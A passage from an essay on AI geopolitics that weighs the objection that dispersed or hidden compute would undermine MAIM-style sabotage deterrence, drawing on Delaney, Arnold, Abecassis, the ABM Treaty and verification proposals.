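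A first attack could also speed up dispersal. The strike model's author expects that a state that had suffered one would move its AI projects into scattered, hardened facilities under military or intelligence control. *Against racing to AGI* describes a similar danger even without an attack. A well-funded project could use many AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working as a result, rivals could threaten the project only with missiles, and they might fire at the wrong datacenter because the project had begun to hide.

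Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM could still help if a rival refused to stop, because threats aimed specifically at an intelligence recursion might persuade the rival to develop AI in a less dangerous way. This could work if a recursion required a conspicuous concentration of hardware and safer methods did not attract attacks. The argument is less convincing if the rival could scatter the recursion and expected to lose only a few months.

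### Delaney's estimate

Delaney argues that compute is still very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage. If the United States tried to keep racing by dispersing or burying its hardware, he argues, protecting it would take time and money while China caught up. He thinks a determined China could do significant damage without nuclear weapons. Partly for this reason, he expects the United States would probably back down.

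His overall estimate of about 25% reflects the diffuse-target objection, but also China's fear of escalation, American domestic politics and the chance that superintelligence would not overcome nuclear deterrence. Someone could therefore reject the objection completely and still think MAIM unlikely to work.

Delaney treats the three claims in the estimate as largely independent, but dispersal would weaken two of them. It would make it less likely that China's attacks would cause a long enough delay and that the United States would then back down. If dispersal lowered both probabilities from 60% to 40%, the chance that all three claims hold would fall from about 25% to 11%. The lower figures are only an illustration, and a state that had not yet dispersed its compute would have no reason to count on them.

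## Can rivals still see a scattered project, or agree to keep AI concentrated?

To attack a scattered project, a state must first find the sites and recognise what they are for. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, doubts that the United States and China can watch each other well enough to do this reliably. In his August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, he argues that each could easily misjudge how close the other is to superintelligence, which would make MAIM unstable.

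### What datacenters reveal

Hendrycks and his co-authors emphasise watching compute, chips and datacenters. Arnold thinks these are a poor guide to progress. New algorithms, model architectures and more efficient use of data may matter just as much, and a laboratory can make these advances without putting up a building.

Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than leading American models and needed far less infrastructure, partly because of better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets. Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggested that American intelligence agencies had not warned them.

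DeepSeek published its model for anyone to download, but a secretive developer that made a similar advance would have given no such notice. The example supports the diffuse-target objection's claim that projects can shrink better than its claim that they can scatter. Even the support for shrinking is limited, because DeepSeek largely caught up with the leading American companies but did not overtake them. Someone watching only the largest datacenters would have missed that DeepSeek was close behind, but would probably still have identified the leaders.

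Arnold also worries about the number of places to watch. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several worksites, and more in allied countries, such as Mistral in France. That many laboratories would be hard for an intelligence service to monitor even if each trained its models in a single building, and splitting training runs across sites would add to the work.

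Even accurate intelligence on a rival's project could arrive too late if progress came in sudden jumps. Abecassis raises the same problem about an intelligence recursion, which he thinks might move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Months might be enough to detect unusual activity at a known datacenter, but a rival that first had to find a hundred unknown ones would have much less time to spare.

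### Missed projects and mistaken attacks

Arnold describes two kinds of error. In a false negative, a state misses a real danger. For example, American agencies might fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory had started using a powerful new architecture, and China could then reach superintelligence unopposed. In a false positive, a state sees a danger that isn't there. The United States might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage a supposed superintelligence project when China was only planning a nationwide cloud computing service.

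A government that waits for better evidence may wait too long, but acting on weak evidence may start a conflict over nothing. Arnold fears that this dilemma could lead to a spiral in which each side considers attacking first because it expects the other to do so.

A state can also be right that a dangerous project exists but wrong about where it is. *Against racing to AGI* describes a hypothetical missile strike on the wrong datacenter. Such an attack would leave the real project running and could lead to nuclear war.

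Scattering makes this mistake more likely. Suppose a government hides the 126 small sites from the earlier example among 2,000 ordinary datacenters of similar size. If a rival's analysts identify 90% of the project's sites and wrongly flag only 5% of the others, their list will contain about 113 real targets and 100 ordinary datacenters.

In the earlier example, an attacker had to disable 81 sites to delay the project by six months. If the attacker chose at random from this list, it would have to hit about 152 buildings to reach 81 real targets, and about 71 of them would have nothing to do with the project. The error rates are invented, but even good analysts would produce many false alarms if ordinary datacenters greatly outnumbered the project's sites.

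### Spies and inspectors

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Frightened states might attack early with or without MAIM, they say, but MAIM would encourage them to communicate, escalate gradually and accept inspections. This is a good reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does less to show that deterrence would work, because a state that expects its project to stay hidden has little reason to hold back.

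Another reply is that states do not have to rely on satellites, because the lax security that Hendrycks and Khoja describe also exposes AI companies to spying. Scattering the chips would do little to prevent this, since the project would still need researchers who understood its purpose and software that coordinated its sites. A single informant or security breach could therefore expose the whole network. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose giving AI companies the highest level of cybersecurity, partly so that rivals can still see what the companies are doing.

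Arnold accepts that American laboratories are vulnerable to spies, but he thinks Chinese ones are much harder to infiltrate. Leading Chinese companies have close ties to the government, which faces fewer limits on domestic surveillance. China might therefore see American projects clearly while the United States had to guess about Chinese ones. Spying can also raise tensions, because monitoring a rival's progress looks much like stealing its technology. Either side might also plant false information to appear further behind than it is.

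Inspections could make states less dependent on spies. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of datacenters and methods for checking where chips are. Arnold's objection, that these tools did not exist in 2025 and might come too late, still largely applies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could probably verify compliance with rules for AI in datacenters within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need verification hardware in datacenters and a facility that both sides trusted to check sensitive data without revealing it.

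Tools for verifying AI workloads were still not ready for use in December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a LessWrong post by a writer who says he is not an expert. He thinks a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting datacenters down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the datacenters reopen. Inspectors can already check that a known datacenter is idle, but they can't yet reliably tell whether a working one is serving customers or running an intelligence recursion, a distinction MAIM depends on.

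Governments and researchers are still preparing to verify agreements on AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a recent RAND strategy that recommends, among other things, that the United States build technology to verify possible agreements. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on the history of nuclear arms control to argue that experts should do the technical work now, even if a political agreement seems unlikely.

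Inspectors also have to know which buildings to visit. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large datacenters that governments could declare (80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*). He thinks the first verification equipment would cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new datacenter.

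The remaining 1% would still equal about 157,000 H100s, based on Epoch AI's count of the world's chips at the end of 2025. That is roughly half the capacity of the largest datacenters at the time. These chips probably have many owners, and Kokotajlo argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This would do more to reassure a state worried about domination than one worried about loss of control.

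In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that developers could evade compute rules by using small clusters, at extra cost, and that chip tracking and whistleblower programmes are among the best remedies. Both could help expose a project even when its buildings looked ordinary.

### Agreeing to stay vulnerable

The defenders' strongest answer to the diffuse-target objection is to keep AI projects vulnerable, as the unsigned comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay proposes. The commenter suggests that states could agree to concentrate their compute, to disclose its amount, location and use, and not to harden it. A state could impose some of these conditions alone, for instance by threatening to attack any large underground datacenter while it is being built, but others would need both sides to agree.

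Under the proposal, states can choose to prevent dispersal. The closest Cold War precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's missiles. Each feared that a well-defended rival might risk a nuclear first strike, and that without a treaty both sides would race to build defences and the missiles to overwhelm them. The treaty allowed each side two small defensive sites, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one.

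The ABM Treaty shows that rivals who distrust each other can still agree to leave themselves exposed to attack. But it was easier to monitor than a ban on scattered AI projects would be. Missile defences needed huge radars that took years to build, and satellites could watch for them. American intelligence spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. A gigawatt datacenter is similarly conspicuous, but a hundred small sites in ordinary commercial buildings are hard to spot, so states would need to negotiate limits before projects had dispersed very far.

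An AI agreement would also differ from the ABM Treaty in what it leaves exposed. The treaty left cities exposed, but each country had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. An AI agreement would expose the AI projects, so a state might hope to gain a lead by destroying its rival's datacenters. The commenter sees no general reason why the victim could not sabotage the attacker's project in return. This is plausible, because the missiles and cyber units needed to retaliate would not normally depend on the damaged AI project. The temptation to strike first would be greater if one side had secretly dispersed its chips and expected to lose much less in the exchange.

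The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. The treaty had lasted 30 years, much longer than MAIM's proponents need an AI agreement to last. But the United States then took about two years to install the first interceptors of its new missile defence system. A state leaving an AI agreement might be able to reassign existing chips much faster, and six months could be a long time during an intelligence recursion.

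The American government said it needed missile defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states, which the treaty with Moscow did not restrain. Datacenters face similar threats. After Iranian drones struck Amazon's facilities in March 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps published a list of targets that included dozens of sites run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies (Balents, 2026). In June, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) called for at least $500 billion of extra investment in AI compute and $2 billion in cyber and physical defences by 2030. It also called for spare datacenter capacity so that computing could continue after an attack. These steps would protect American AI against Iran, but would also make it harder for China to sabotage.

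The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, gives a more detailed version of agreed vulnerability. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put them in secure datacenters that both sides could audit. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that each state might hold a kill switch for its rival's new datacenters. Alternatively, the United States could build its new datacenters in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so that either side could destroy the other's new compute without bloodshed.

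Such an agreement would answer much of the diffuse-target objection, because it would keep the hardware visible and easy to destroy. *AI 2040* puts the chance of this agreement, or something like it, at only 5–20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that countries such as Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own and would bargain over their role. He also argues that vulnerability does not necessarily make rivals more cautious. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan explains how states would watch and threaten each other's compute but includes almost nothing on how they would make decisions together.

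Frontier AI development would be easier to monitor if it all took place at one shared location. But *5 plan a scenarios*, a LessWrong post comparing alternatives, notes that countries would have to agree on where to put the site and how to settle disputes. Participants might also smuggle out algorithmic discoveries, which inspectors could not stop by counting chips.

### Getting the first inspection

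MAIM's proponents argue that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack a project for crossing a red line unless it can tell when the project has crossed it, which may require inspections. The state could instead threaten assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in. Abecassis considers this unprecedented and close to blackmail, and warns that states would need to examine very carefully any access they gained this way.

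Rivals can press for inspections more easily while AI remains concentrated. A state can already see large datacenters without their owners' permission. If an owner refused inspections, the state could threaten the datacenter without first proving that it housed an intelligence recursion. The commenter's proposed threat against underground datacenters works in a similar way. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage could provide one. But once a project was scattered among ordinary buildings, a rival might not know which ones to ask to inspect.

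Abecassis prefers to draw red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute needed for frontier AI. Both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, which even its developers struggle to predict and which can improve after the main training run. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. It would also mean trying to stop anyone from developing advanced AI at all, while MAIM's proponents focus on particularly dangerous activities such as an intelligence recursion.

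A red line against gathering too many chips in one place would give developers a new reason to spread them out, the opposite of what an agreement to keep AI concentrated would encourage. A red line at chip production avoids this problem, because scattering datacenters does not hide the factories that supply them. But it would do little about the millions of chips already in use, and better algorithms would keep letting their owners do more with them.

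### Dispersal as a strategy

A state could disperse its AI project deliberately. Delaney suggests that people who would rather see the United States race should favour hardening its datacenters and investing in distributed training, in case AI development has to go underground. He says people who prefer MAIM should want datacenters in remote places, as Hendrycks does, partly so that sabotage is less likely to escalate.

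A government that wants MAIM to work therefore has to avoid scattering its own AI projects as well as watch for its rival doing so. Companies already link distant sites to get enough electricity, which makes this harder. An agreement could still allow a network of large datacenters if the owner declared every site and left it open to inspection and attack. Delaney thinks verification would be crucial if such a standoff had to last for years, because a state that doubted its rival's compliance would be tempted to break out first.

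Some RAND analysts would rather make AI harder to disrupt. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to get through the arrival of human-level AI safely, whichever country develops it first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They recommend a more resilient "AI ecosystem" and defences against rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons.

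The abstract of the Rideout paper does not mention dispersal, but an unsigned blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists it among the strategy's measures, alongside hardening and redundancy. The review is weak, second-hand evidence, though dispersal would fit the strategy's emphasis on resilience. The review also warns that China might see such protection as preparation for a breakout.

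Resilience has a clear advantage over MAIM because a state can improve its own defences without knowing exactly what its rival is doing. But the United States could not easily combine the two approaches. It would be asking China to leave Chinese AI projects exposed while making American ones much harder to attack, and China would have little reason to agree.
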